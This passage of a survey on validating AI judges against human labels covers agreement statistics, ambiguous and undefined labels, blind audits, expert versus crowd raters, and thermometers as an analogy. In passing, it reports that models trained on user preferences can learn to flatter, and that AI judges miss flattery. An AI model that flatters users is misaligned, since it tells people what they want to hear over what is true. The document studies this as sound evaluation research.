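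Ties can also create an apparent lead. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two AI judges compared research ideas on 150 items. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as a person 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 65%, while two people gave the same answer only 44% of the time. But the judges did not directly contradict people in 90% and 93% of cases, respectively, and people did not contradict each other in 90%. Most of the judges' lead therefore came from differences in when raters declared a tie, and the judges were hardly any better than people at predicting which idea a person would favour.

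AI judges did not match human agreement in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026). Two people compared pairs of chatbot answers about health checkups and agreed at a kappa of 0.810, while the AI judges' kappas with these people ranged from 0.363 to 0.778. Most of the judges scored the answers one at a time instead of comparing them directly, so the comparison with people was not quite fair. The two people had no clinical training, so their agreement doesn't establish that their choices were medically sound.

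### Safety labels

The most favourable safety result comes from *Chain of Risk* (2026), in which three people and two AI judges rated the severity of safety failures from 1 to 5. The average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.799 for models' reasoning and 0.820 for their final answers, compared with 0.742 and 0.780 between two people. But the sample had only 80 items, and correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness, so a judge that rated every failure one point lower than a person did would still correlate perfectly with that person.

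*DistressBench* (2026) used a much larger sample, in which three raters each made 2,908 yes-or-no judgments on whether chatbots met standards for supporting people in crisis. Kappa was 0.640 among the raters and 0.732 for a panel of AI judges. The panel's kappa was also higher when averaged across the separate dimensions of support (0.563 against 0.434).

Pooling could explain a lead of this size. The three raters were unanimous on 75% of judgments, so pairs of raters agreed about 83% of the time on average. If their errors were independent and equally common for both answers, each rater would be right about 91% of the time. A fourth rater of the same accuracy would then match the majority of the three at a kappa of about 0.76. The panel's kappa of 0.732 is therefore compatible with judgments no better than one person's.

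*EUDAIMONIA*, which tests chatbots for harmful social behaviour, shows how much an overall figure can hide. Its second validation study compared three AI judges with individual people on 180 replies, 20 for each of nine behaviours. Each reply had two human labels.

| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | 95.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
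| Expressing emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Deferring to the user | 80.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| All nine behaviours | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to people, but it had an advantage because the researchers had revised the scoring instructions until its verdicts matched their own reading. With only 20 replies per behaviour, a gap of five or ten points could easily be due to chance, but the gap on flattery is at least 20 points for every judge. This failure matters for alignment because users tend to reward flattery, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to flatter them.

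A judge can also be too lenient, which an agreement score may not reveal. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) asked clinicians and four AI judges whether medical chatbots had responded appropriately when important information was missing. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the 50 responses, and all four AI judges approved more than the stricter clinician. The paper treats safety rates from AI judges as optimistic, but 50 responses are too few to estimate how optimistic they are, given that the clinicians differed by 18 percentage points.

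AI judges sometimes fail even when people agree strongly. On a data set about loneliness, Omar and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.90 among people, which fell to 0.61 with the best judge on the panel. No judge passed on that data set or on one about hate speech. Random human error can't explain the loneliness result, because the human labels were highly consistent. The software-engineering judges that He and colleagues reanalysed also fell short of people overall.

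A judge can also match raters as a whole but not every group among them. Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations that records the raters' age, education, gender and race. Human alpha was only 0.20. Four judges passed with their best prompts when the researchers drew panels from all raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

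## What could make a preference label correct

An AI judge can be more accurate than a human rater only if the question they are judging has a correct answer. A rater who prefers one of two chatbot replies may mean that the other contains a false statement, that it breaks the developer's policy, or just that it was less pleasant to read. The recorded label is the same in each case. Some labels are evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on the rater's choice, so better evidence can overturn them. Others leave much less room for correction because the rater's choice is part of what makes the answer true.

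### Five things a label can be about

| What the label is about | Example | Role of the person's label | Could an AI judge be more right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact independent of the rater | Whether code runs | Evidence | Yes |
| The correct application of a written rule | Whether a reply breaks a ban on financial advice | Evidence, if the rule covers the case | Yes, if the rule covers the case |
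| The rater's own preference | Which of two poems the rater likes more | Part of what makes the answer true | Only by catching slips |
| The preference of a population | Which poem most readers like more | One vote, and weak evidence about the other votes | Yes, by predicting the votes better |
| What the rater would prefer if informed and attentive | Which investment advice the rater would pick after checking it | Evidence, although the rater's values still decide | Yes, about things the rater missed |

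Whether code runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a judge that executes it can correct a panel of programmers. Rules leave more room for doubt. If a rule bans financial advice, a rater who overlooks a sentence recommending a particular stock has misapplied it. But the rule may not make clear whether "most people should save more" counts as advice. In that case, neither a person nor a judge can find the answer in the rule, so whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide.

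A label that records a person's own preference is the hardest to overrule. If someone likes poem A more, A is the correct label even if every critic and every model rates B higher. The person can still click the wrong button, and an AI judge with access to their earlier choices might detect the mistake. The correction would change only the record of the preference, and the person could confirm it.

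If a preference label is meant to capture what a population prefers, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of readers prefer poem A. Two readers picked at random make the same choice 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a judge that always picks A matches a random reader 60% of the time. The judge is right about what most readers prefer, but its choice doesn't reflect what the other 40% prefer.

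An informed preference is what the rater would choose if they knew the relevant facts and paid attention. An AI judge may have facts that the rater missed, but it also has to predict how the rater would weigh them. Researchers can check that prediction by giving the rater those facts and asking again. The check works only if any change of mind comes from the facts rather than from skilful writing. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's persuasive writing may have swayed some of the raters who were willing to change their votes.

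Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who label training data. They can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about a community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The role determines how developers should check the labels. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are all trying to identify the same fact or follow the same designers' wishes, but a poor one when they represent a population with varied tastes, because accurate labels should then differ. For community standards, Coyne recommends recording the percentage of raters who gave each answer instead of a single majority label.

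### A dose, a joke, an insult and a summary

Suppose two chatbots tell a parent how much of a medicine to give a child. Answer A is warm and clear but recommends ten times the safe dose, while answer B is dry and correct. A rater with no medical training prefers A. The label correctly records which answer the rater liked, but it is wrong about which answer is safer and about which one the rater would want, since hardly anyone who knew about the dose would still choose A. Adding more untrained raters might not help, because they could easily miss the same error. An AI judge that catches the error is more accurate about safety than these raters, yet it would score lower on a test of agreement with them. Coyne treats medication dosage as a factual matter and recommends choosing annotators with expertise in such matters.

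A rater's preference between two jokes usually can't be factually wrong. If a rater finds joke A funnier, no judge can show that B was funnier to that rater. A judge may correctly predict that most people would laugh more at B, which is useful to a developer with a million users, but this is a prediction about the population rather than about that rater. Informed preference is also a doubtful standard for jokes. A rater who missed a pun might enjoy it after an explanation, but explanations often spoil jokes, so it is unclear why the better-informed reaction should count for more.

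Suppose a manager writes "nice work, genius" to a colleague. The manager either meant to be cruel or did not, but raters have little evidence either way. A platform's rules determine whether the message counts as harassment there. In Coyne's view, a community's standards determine whether it is offensive. A judge that knows a group's slang could estimate better than an outside rater how many of the group's members would take offence. Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, a theory about how people's social position affects what they know, to argue that outsiders often fail to anticipate how something will harm a group. A panel of outsiders could therefore be unanimous and still be wrong about the harm.

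Word count alone doesn't settle which summary is more concise, although conciseness seems more objective than humour. Raters may disagree about whether a 30-word summary that omits the main finding is more concise than a 50-word summary that includes it. A developer could define a summary as concise if every sentence adds a key point. People and AI judges could then make mistakes in applying the definition, and an AI judge could apply it more accurately than a hurried person. Without a definition, the label also depends on how much detail the rater likes.

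### One label for several questions

Developers often ask raters only which answer is better. Suppose three raters compare two replies to a question about headaches. One picks A for its accuracy, another picks A for its friendly tone, and the third picks B because they guess that the company wants a cautious chatbot. The majority label is A, but each rater answered a different question.

Coyne calls this fragmentation, blames it on vague instructions, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, the company told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Annotators could have taken this to refer to company policy, their own values or their community's standards. OpenAI's researchers stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences,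 and agreement with them below 75% counted against a candidate annotator. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. The same word can therefore mean different things in the two companies' labels, and a judge that does well on one set may do worse on the other without being any less capable.

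Coyne proposes splitting the task. Qualified people could check factual accuracy, a representative sample could rate offensiveness, and the developer could decide on tone. Researchers would then know which parts an AI judge might reasonably overrule a person on. The split doesn't settle how much each part should count when they conflict, such as when the more accurate answer is also ruder. A single overall label doesn't avoid this problem, because each rater applies their own unstated weights.

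### When a rater finds two answers reasonable

A narrow question can still have more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace this to two causes in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a revised version of the paper mentioned earlier. An item may lack context, as when a remark's tone depends on who made it, or the property being rated may be poorly defined, as toxicity often is. Rating indeterminacy is more than disagreement between people, because one person may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

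Most rating tasks force people who find both answers reasonable to choose one. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 30 accept both. If those who accept both all answer "no", the pooled label is "no" by 60 to 40, even though 70 people consider "yes" reasonable.

Suppose researchers ask two judges the same question many times. Judge 1 has the same spread of views as the human raters but answers "yes" whenever it accepts both "yes" and "no". Judge 2 never accepts both.

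| | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both | Answers "yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

On forced choices, Judge 2 matches people perfectly, while Judge 1 gets the pooled label wrong. But a website might remove a comment if at least half of raters would accept calling it toxic. It would then remove this comment based on people's or Judge 1's ratings, but keep it based on Judge 2's. The usual validation on forced choices would therefore select the worse judge for this website.

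In this example, people and Judge 2 give identical forced choices despite having different views. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Researchers can recover the full range of views from forced choices only if the task has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. MT-Bench discouraged ties, so some of its votes were probably forced choices between answers the raters found equally good.

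Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model both for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable. When models accepted several answers, they differed greatly in how they chose among them. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single answers and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers compared the full sets of reasonable answers instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude was 30% worse than Mistral at matching people's decisions about which comments to filter out.

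The human data behind these rankings contained only forced choices, however, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates. The usual agreement measures selected inferior judges even when the assumed rate was low, and the losses grew as it rose. This is strong evidence that forced choices can reverse a ranking of judges, but nobody yet knows how often they do so in practice. Finding out need not take much new data. In the researchers' simulations, most of the distortion could be corrected with 100 items for which people gave both a forced choice and every answer they would accept.

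### Disagreement as information

Long before AI judges existed, researchers argued that disagreement among human labelers is informative. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which relation a medical sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, all the workers chose "treats". Another sentence described the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, and some workers chose "treats" while others chose "prevents". A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state this. The split showed that the sentence was unclear, and a majority label would have hidden that.

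Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence to get a stable pattern of answers, far more than the two or three raters in many validations of AI judges. They also found that medical experts sometimes answered a different question from the crowd. Given a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, experts marked haemophilia as the cause because they knew this to be true. Crowd workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation, which was correct for what the sentence expressed.

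In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. A majority label makes sense when the question is whether an image contains a bird, but much less sense when it is whether a comment is toxic. Plank cites a study of inferences from text that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and urges researchers to publish each person's labels and compare models with the whole distribution of labels. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticised the field for still treating disagreement as technical noise.

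Some disagreement is noise, though, because people get tired, skim and click the wrong button. Plank excludes slips of attention from the definition of human label variation and calls separating errors from real variation an open problem. Aroyo and Welty tried to separate them by looking at each worker's whole record. They set aside the least clear sentences, then flagged workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. This protects a minority whose members agree with each other, but it could still flag a careful worker with unusual views.

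The crowd workers in Nakamura and colleagues' study of political texts showed both kinds of disagreement. Two random crowd labels were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts that most divided the language models than on those that divided them least, so the workers' disagreement reflected the difficulty of the texts. But the workers also often disagreed with the specialists on the easier texts, where the specialists almost always agreed with each other. Ambiguity can't explain much of that gap, so inattention or a poor grasp of the instructions is a more likely cause.

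### What clearer rules change

If vague instructions cause disagreement, better instructions should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by asking three human coders whether texts from a study of international crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. With the first codebook (the written instructions), the coders' agreement had an alpha of about 0.27. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions, stated more explicitly what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When the same coders labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64.

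Several recent models reached agreement of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders under the new codebook. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions. The human coders also wrote the new codebook, so some of their improvement may have come from the process of revision. No group labelled the texts twice under the old codebook, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clearer rules from that of practice. Still, most of the stronger models also improved without such practice, which suggests that the rules themselves helped.

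Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better labels, though. Aroyo and Welty call the belief that detailed guidelines help a "myth" of annotation, because such guidelines can force people into choices they don't think are valid. One of their examples is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". An official guideline required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to mark Lewinsky as located in the capital, even though the sentence suggests she wasn't there.

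Nakamura and colleagues recognise the same danger, noting that counting a keyword would be easy to replicate but would often miss the concept. Using their revised codebook, they disagreed with the original study's annotators about as often as with each other, which is some evidence that the new rules didn't move them away from the original concept.

Clearer rules make it easier to tell which label is correct by changing what the label measures, and this danger is greater for preferences. If raters always had to choose the shorter of two correct answers, they would agree almost perfectly, and an AI judge could apply the rule more accurately than tired people could. But the labels would no longer show which answer anyone preferred. Developers should therefore use such a rule only when they want to measure which answer follows it.

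### Reporting a range when some labels are undefined

Some items remain ambiguous under any sensible rule. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving these labels undefined and calculating how much they could affect the result. Suppose researchers want to know what share of 100 texts contain negative campaigning. Fifty clearly do, 30 clearly don't, and 20 could go either way. The researchers would report a range from 50%, if none of the 20 ambiguous texts count as negative campaigning, to 70%, if all of them do.

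In symbols, let Ŷ be 1 for a text with a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and let A be 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 otherwise. For N texts, the bounds are

lower bound = (1/N) Σ (1 − A)Ŷ

upper bound = (1/N) Σ [(1 − A)Ŷ + A]

The distance between the bounds is the share of ambiguous texts. Dropping the 20 ambiguous texts would instead give a single figure of 62.5% (50 out of 80), which looks more precise but is correct only if the ambiguous texts would split the same way as the clear ones.

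A range can still support a firm conclusion. If 50% to 70% of one chatbot's replies are acceptable and 75% to 80% of another's are, the second chatbot is better however one settles the ambiguous cases. If the second chatbot's range were 60% to 75%, ranking the two would require deciding how to treat those cases.

Checking every text for ambiguity would be slow, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate the share of ambiguous texts from disagreement among models, then correct the estimate using a random sample that researchers check themselves. Suppose the models' disagreement marks 20% of 1,000 texts as ambiguous. The researchers check a random 100 and find 26 ambiguous texts, where the models' disagreement had marked only 20. They would raise the estimate for the whole set by six points, to 26%.

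The method relies on people to recognise when a second reading is defensible. If they miss ambiguous texts, the range will be too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise them to mark a text as ambiguous when in doubt. The basic version also requires the labels on clear texts to be correct, and they would not be if people and models all made the same mistake. If most texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

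### Who supplies the gold standard

Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, take the more traditional view that each text has one true label, and study how a model's labelling errors affect later statistics. In one of their examples, people labelled about 28% of social media posts as offensive. GPT-4 labelled 34% of these offensive posts as inoffensive and 15% of the other posts as offensive. Suppose truly offensive posts received ten more replies than others on average. If GPT-4's errors were otherwise unrelated to the number of replies, an analysis based on its labels would show a difference of only about five, because each group would contain posts that belong in the other.

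The estimate shrinks but keeps its direction, and Bisbee and Spirling conclude that such errors will rarely overturn a study's findings. Researchers can often correct for the shrinkage, but they need a gold-standard sample to measure how often the model makes each kind of error. Bisbee and Spirling would let them label this sample by hand or with a leading model. Nakamura and colleagues cite the pair's 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, as part of a growing literature that doubts whether human labels are free of error. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of language models in political science, likewise argues that human gold standards become less secure as models match or exceed people, which makes it more important to check whether labels capture the intended concept.

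Whether a leading model can supply the gold standard depends on what the labels describe. In another of Bisbee and Spirling's examples, models guessed politicians' parties from their tweets. Researchers can check those guesses against recorded party membership without relying on anyone's judgment, but there is no such record for offensiveness. If offensiveness depends on what a community finds offensive, GPT-4's 34% figure measures how often it disagreed with one group of coders, who may not represent that community. A stronger model could replace the coders only if it predicted the community's reactions better than they did, and researchers would have to ask members of the community to find out.

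## What outside evidence shows when judges and people disagree

When an AI judge and a person give different labels, collecting more labels of the same kind may not reveal which one is right. Researchers need evidence that could count against either, and the strongest is an outcome that anyone can check, such as whether code runs. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al.) tested judges on pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, using labels that reflected objective correctness. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing.

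Where no such check exists, researchers often turn to experts. An expert's label deserves more weight if the expert knows something relevant that an ordinary rater doesn't, such as the safe dose of a medicine. Sometimes experts also have authority over the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that three models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and that another model's grades for their answers differed substantially from the examining committee's. The committee's grades carry extra weight because its members belong to the profession that the exam controls entry to.

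Researchers can also ask the same person again, with more time or information. This suits questions of preference, because the answer still depends on the person's own values. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *PrivacyAlign*, where they asked people whether messages written by AI agents leaked private information. Each person answered first, then saw an AI-written summary of each message's contents and could revise their answer. The summary contained no opinion on whether sharing the information was appropriate, so it was less likely to sway people than GPT-4's arguments were on MT-Bench.

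### How a blind audit works

In a blind audit, qualified people recheck disputed items without knowing which label came from the model. A thorough audit has four steps:

1. The researchers collect the items on which the judge and the human label differ, and add a random sample of items on which they agree.
2. They shuffle the items and hide both labels.
3. At least two adjudicators label each item independently, with enough time and access to sources. They then discuss the items on which they differ, and may mark an item as undecidable.
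4. The researchers reveal the original labels and count how often each side was right.

Suppose a judge and a set of human labels differ on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and adjudicators side with the judge on 60 and with the human labels on 40. The judge is right on 20 more items overall, because the two are either both right or both wrong on the other 900. The disputed items show which is more accurate, but estimating the accuracy of each also requires checking a sample of the agreed items. If the adjudicators find five errors in a random 100 of those 900, there are probably about 45 shared errors. The judge would then be right on about 91.5% of all items and the human labels on about 89.5%.

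Hiding the labels matters because an adjudicator who knows that a confident model chose "yes" may look for reasons to agree with it. But hiding them doesn't remove biases the adjudicators share with the original raters or the model.

### Labels that models flagged as wrong

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this kind of audit on four data sets about factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the source supports the second. The researchers combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, on 160 items from each data set. Two of the researchers then independently rechecked the items on which the combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing the label or the models' answer.

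One source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The second text read "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label marked it unsupported. The models gave a 98% probability that it was supported, and the experts agreed with the models.

| Data set | Models differed from the label | Label was wrong | Share of disputes in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
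| News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These error rates are high for data sets that researchers use to rank models. A standard evaluation would have counted every dispute as a mistake by the models, but across all four data sets, the experts sided with the models in about 46% of disputes and with the original labels in about 54%. That difference is too small to show whether the models or the labels were more accurate overall. The models did clearly better only where they were most confident. When their confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

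Nahum and colleagues rechecked only items on which the models disagreed with the label, so the audit missed any errors that both made, and every correction moved a label towards the models' combined answer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% on the original labels to 83% on the corrected ones, but this design made a fall very unlikely. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other labels from the same data sets, fell from second place among nine models to eighth, perhaps because it had learned to repeat the data sets' mistakes.

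The experts were fallible too. Before discussion, they agreed on 76% of the disputed items, with a kappa of 0.49. Discussion raised this to 93% and 0.85. Some of the change probably came from one expert noticing what the other had missed, but one may also have simply persuaded the other. Ordinary crowd workers would not have been useful adjudicators. Three of them labelled each of 400 items, and their kappa was only 0.07, even after the researchers had rejected obviously low-quality answers.

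### Errors that raters tend to miss

Pooling several labels tends to cancel out careless mistakes, but not a bias that most raters share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether crowd workers share such a bias when they judge confident writing. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

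Crowd workers judged whether an answer was accurate partly by its tone. They missed some factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Inattention doesn't explain this well. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different request, and workers gave the misplaced answer a lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of each quality.

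Overall scores depended even less on truth. Hosking and colleagues compared scores from 1 to 5 given by one group with errors marked by another. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more assured. These results come from models that are now obsolete, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, and the researchers who checked the errors knew what they were testing for. The finding about raters may well still hold for newer models, since better writing makes errors harder to notice.

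Flattery creates a problem similar to the overdose example. If someone writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks for advice, a chatbot can agree politely or explain that colds are viral. Raters who share the mistaken belief will probably prefer the answer that agrees, so their labels record a real preference but are poor evidence of the truth. Researchers could show the raters a reliable medical source and ask them again, or ask about flattery directly. People in the *EUDAIMONIA* study agreed with each other about flattery far more often than the AI judges agreed with them, so replacing them with those judges would have made the labels worse.

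### Crowd workers and professional translators

Machine translation offers an older and larger comparison between ordinary raters and experts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from a 2020 competition. Professional translators marked every error in a passage, up to five. The score usually dropped by five points for a major error and one point for a minor error. Proietti and colleagues later used this method, called MQM, as their reference.

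For Chinese-to-English translation, the competition's crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of the nine entries they scored. The translators using MQM ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

The difference could have come from the scoring method, so the researchers also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to rate the translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked the human translations first and second. The choice of raters therefore affected the ranking even when the scale stayed the same. The crowd workers' average scores ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, so they barely distinguished the best translations from the worst.

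Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics agreed with the experts' MQM ranking better than the competition's own human scores did. Evaluating these metrics against crowd labels would have penalised them for disagreeing with unreliable crowd workers. Expert labels have since become a less secure standard too, because several metrics outranked most human evaluators on the newer test sets that Proietti and colleagues used.

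### Judges on questions they cannot answer

Experts have also exposed a systematic weakness in AI judges. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to write 160 difficult questions with full solutions, which took about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three experts marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure.

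The researchers then gave five of the models pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was correct. They separated the questions each judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong. Each judge worked with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with an expert's. The table gives the kappa between three of the models and the experts.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
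|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Phi 4's choices were no better than chance on questions it could not answer. GPT-4o judged worse when given its own wrong answer as a reference than when given no reference, probably because it compared other answers with its mistake. The judges were also more likely to mark an incorrect answer as correct if they had written it.

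An overall agreement score would hide this weakness if most of the test questions were easy. A developer might validate a judge on questions it can answer, find high agreement with people, and then use it on harder questions where it fails. Newer models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not, but the same weakness could reappear on questions that are too hard for them.

The experts had the reference solutions when they marked the answers, while judges without a reference had to solve the problem first. Some of the experts' advantage therefore came from better information, and much of the judges' disadvantage disappeared when they were given a reference too. Even with the solutions, all three experts gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

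A reference written by a model can also help judges. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. They reached 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that the correctness of a reference matters more than who wrote it, and that people can verify a model's answers instead of writing new ones. Verification is necessary because models can write bad references. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the original MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or contained faulty reasoning.

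### Crowd majorities and judges on privacy

Experts can check answers to factual questions against a solution. Privacy is harder to judge, because whether a message reveals too much depends partly on what people expect. In one of Tamber and colleagues' scenarios, an AI agent had to email a foundation to request a grant for a health fair. GPT-5.5 wrote a good request but included the organisation's bank balance, which the foundation did not need to know.

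The researchers carefully labelled 60 such messages themselves, recording whether each one leaked private information or left out something the task required. They compared their labels with the majority vote of crowd workers and with the labels from four AI judges. The judges worked either unaided or with crowd workers' labels and explanations for another message written for the same task. The figures are kappas, which measure agreement with the researchers' labels.

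| | Leaks, alone | Leaks, with crowd labels | Omissions, alone | Omissions, with crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Crowd majority | 0.62 | | 0.39 | |

Every judge working alone was further from the researchers' labels than the crowd majority was. This is some evidence that people still judge privacy better than recent models, in contrast to the weak performance of crowd workers on translation and factual consistency. However, the majority had the advantage of pooling votes from at least three people, and a single crowd worker might have done no better than GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 saw the crowd labels, it had a small lead over the majority, but with only 60 messages, that lead could be due to chance.

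Human labels helped the judges most on leaks, where all four improved. They also made the judges agree more with each other. On a larger set of new messages, the average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks when the judges were given human labels for other messages on the same task. Some of this increase may have come only from giving every judge the same labels, but the judges also matched the researchers' labels more closely, which suggests that the human labels were informative.

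The researchers' labels show what a few careful people concluded, but unlike the answer to a solved finance problem, they are not an independent record of the truth. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment helps define a privacy violation, and acknowledge that people may legitimately disagree about one. If crowd workers from another culture reached a different conclusion, a more careful reading by the same researchers would not prove those workers wrong.

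### How thermometers replaced the sense of touch

Scientists have replaced a human standard before. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes one case in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, which NYU lecture notes of the same title summarise and quote. People first judged heat by touch. They then built thermoscopes, instruments in which a fluid expands as it gets hotter, and trusted them because the readings mostly agreed with touch. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but gives no number.

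The new instruments could then correct the sense they had been checked against. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water has a single temperature. People can accept this without trusting the thermoscope blindly, because the same water feels different to each hand.

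Under what Chang calls the "principle of respect", the new standard must agree sufficiently with the old one but may contradict it in particular cases. Scientists then used thermoscopes to look for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, and used those points to build thermometers with numbers. Chang calls this repeated correction epistemic iteration.

Scientists also had to correct the fixed points they used to calibrate thermometers. One was the boiling point of water, but in the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water and found that it then did not boil until about 112°C. Scientists eventually used the temperature of steam at a set pressure instead. Reference answers play a similar role for AI judges, and they need the same scrutiny because they can also contain errors, as MT-Bench's did.

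Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points could also disagree between those points. NYU's notes cite Chang's figures for thermometers filled with different liquids, all set to match at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. The physicist Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer that gave the most consistent readings. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that consistency was a minimum requirement for a measurable quantity, not a final proof, and that scientists still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

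### Whether the same conditions hold for AI judges

People could trust thermometers over touch when the two disagreed because several conditions were all met. The same conditions are a rough test of when an AI judge could replace human labels.

| Condition | Factual labels | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The thing measured exists apart from the old standard | Yes | Not for a person's own preference |
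| The new measure agrees with the old one in clear cases | Usually | Often |
| Independent versions of the new measure agree | Varies with the task | Varies with the judge |
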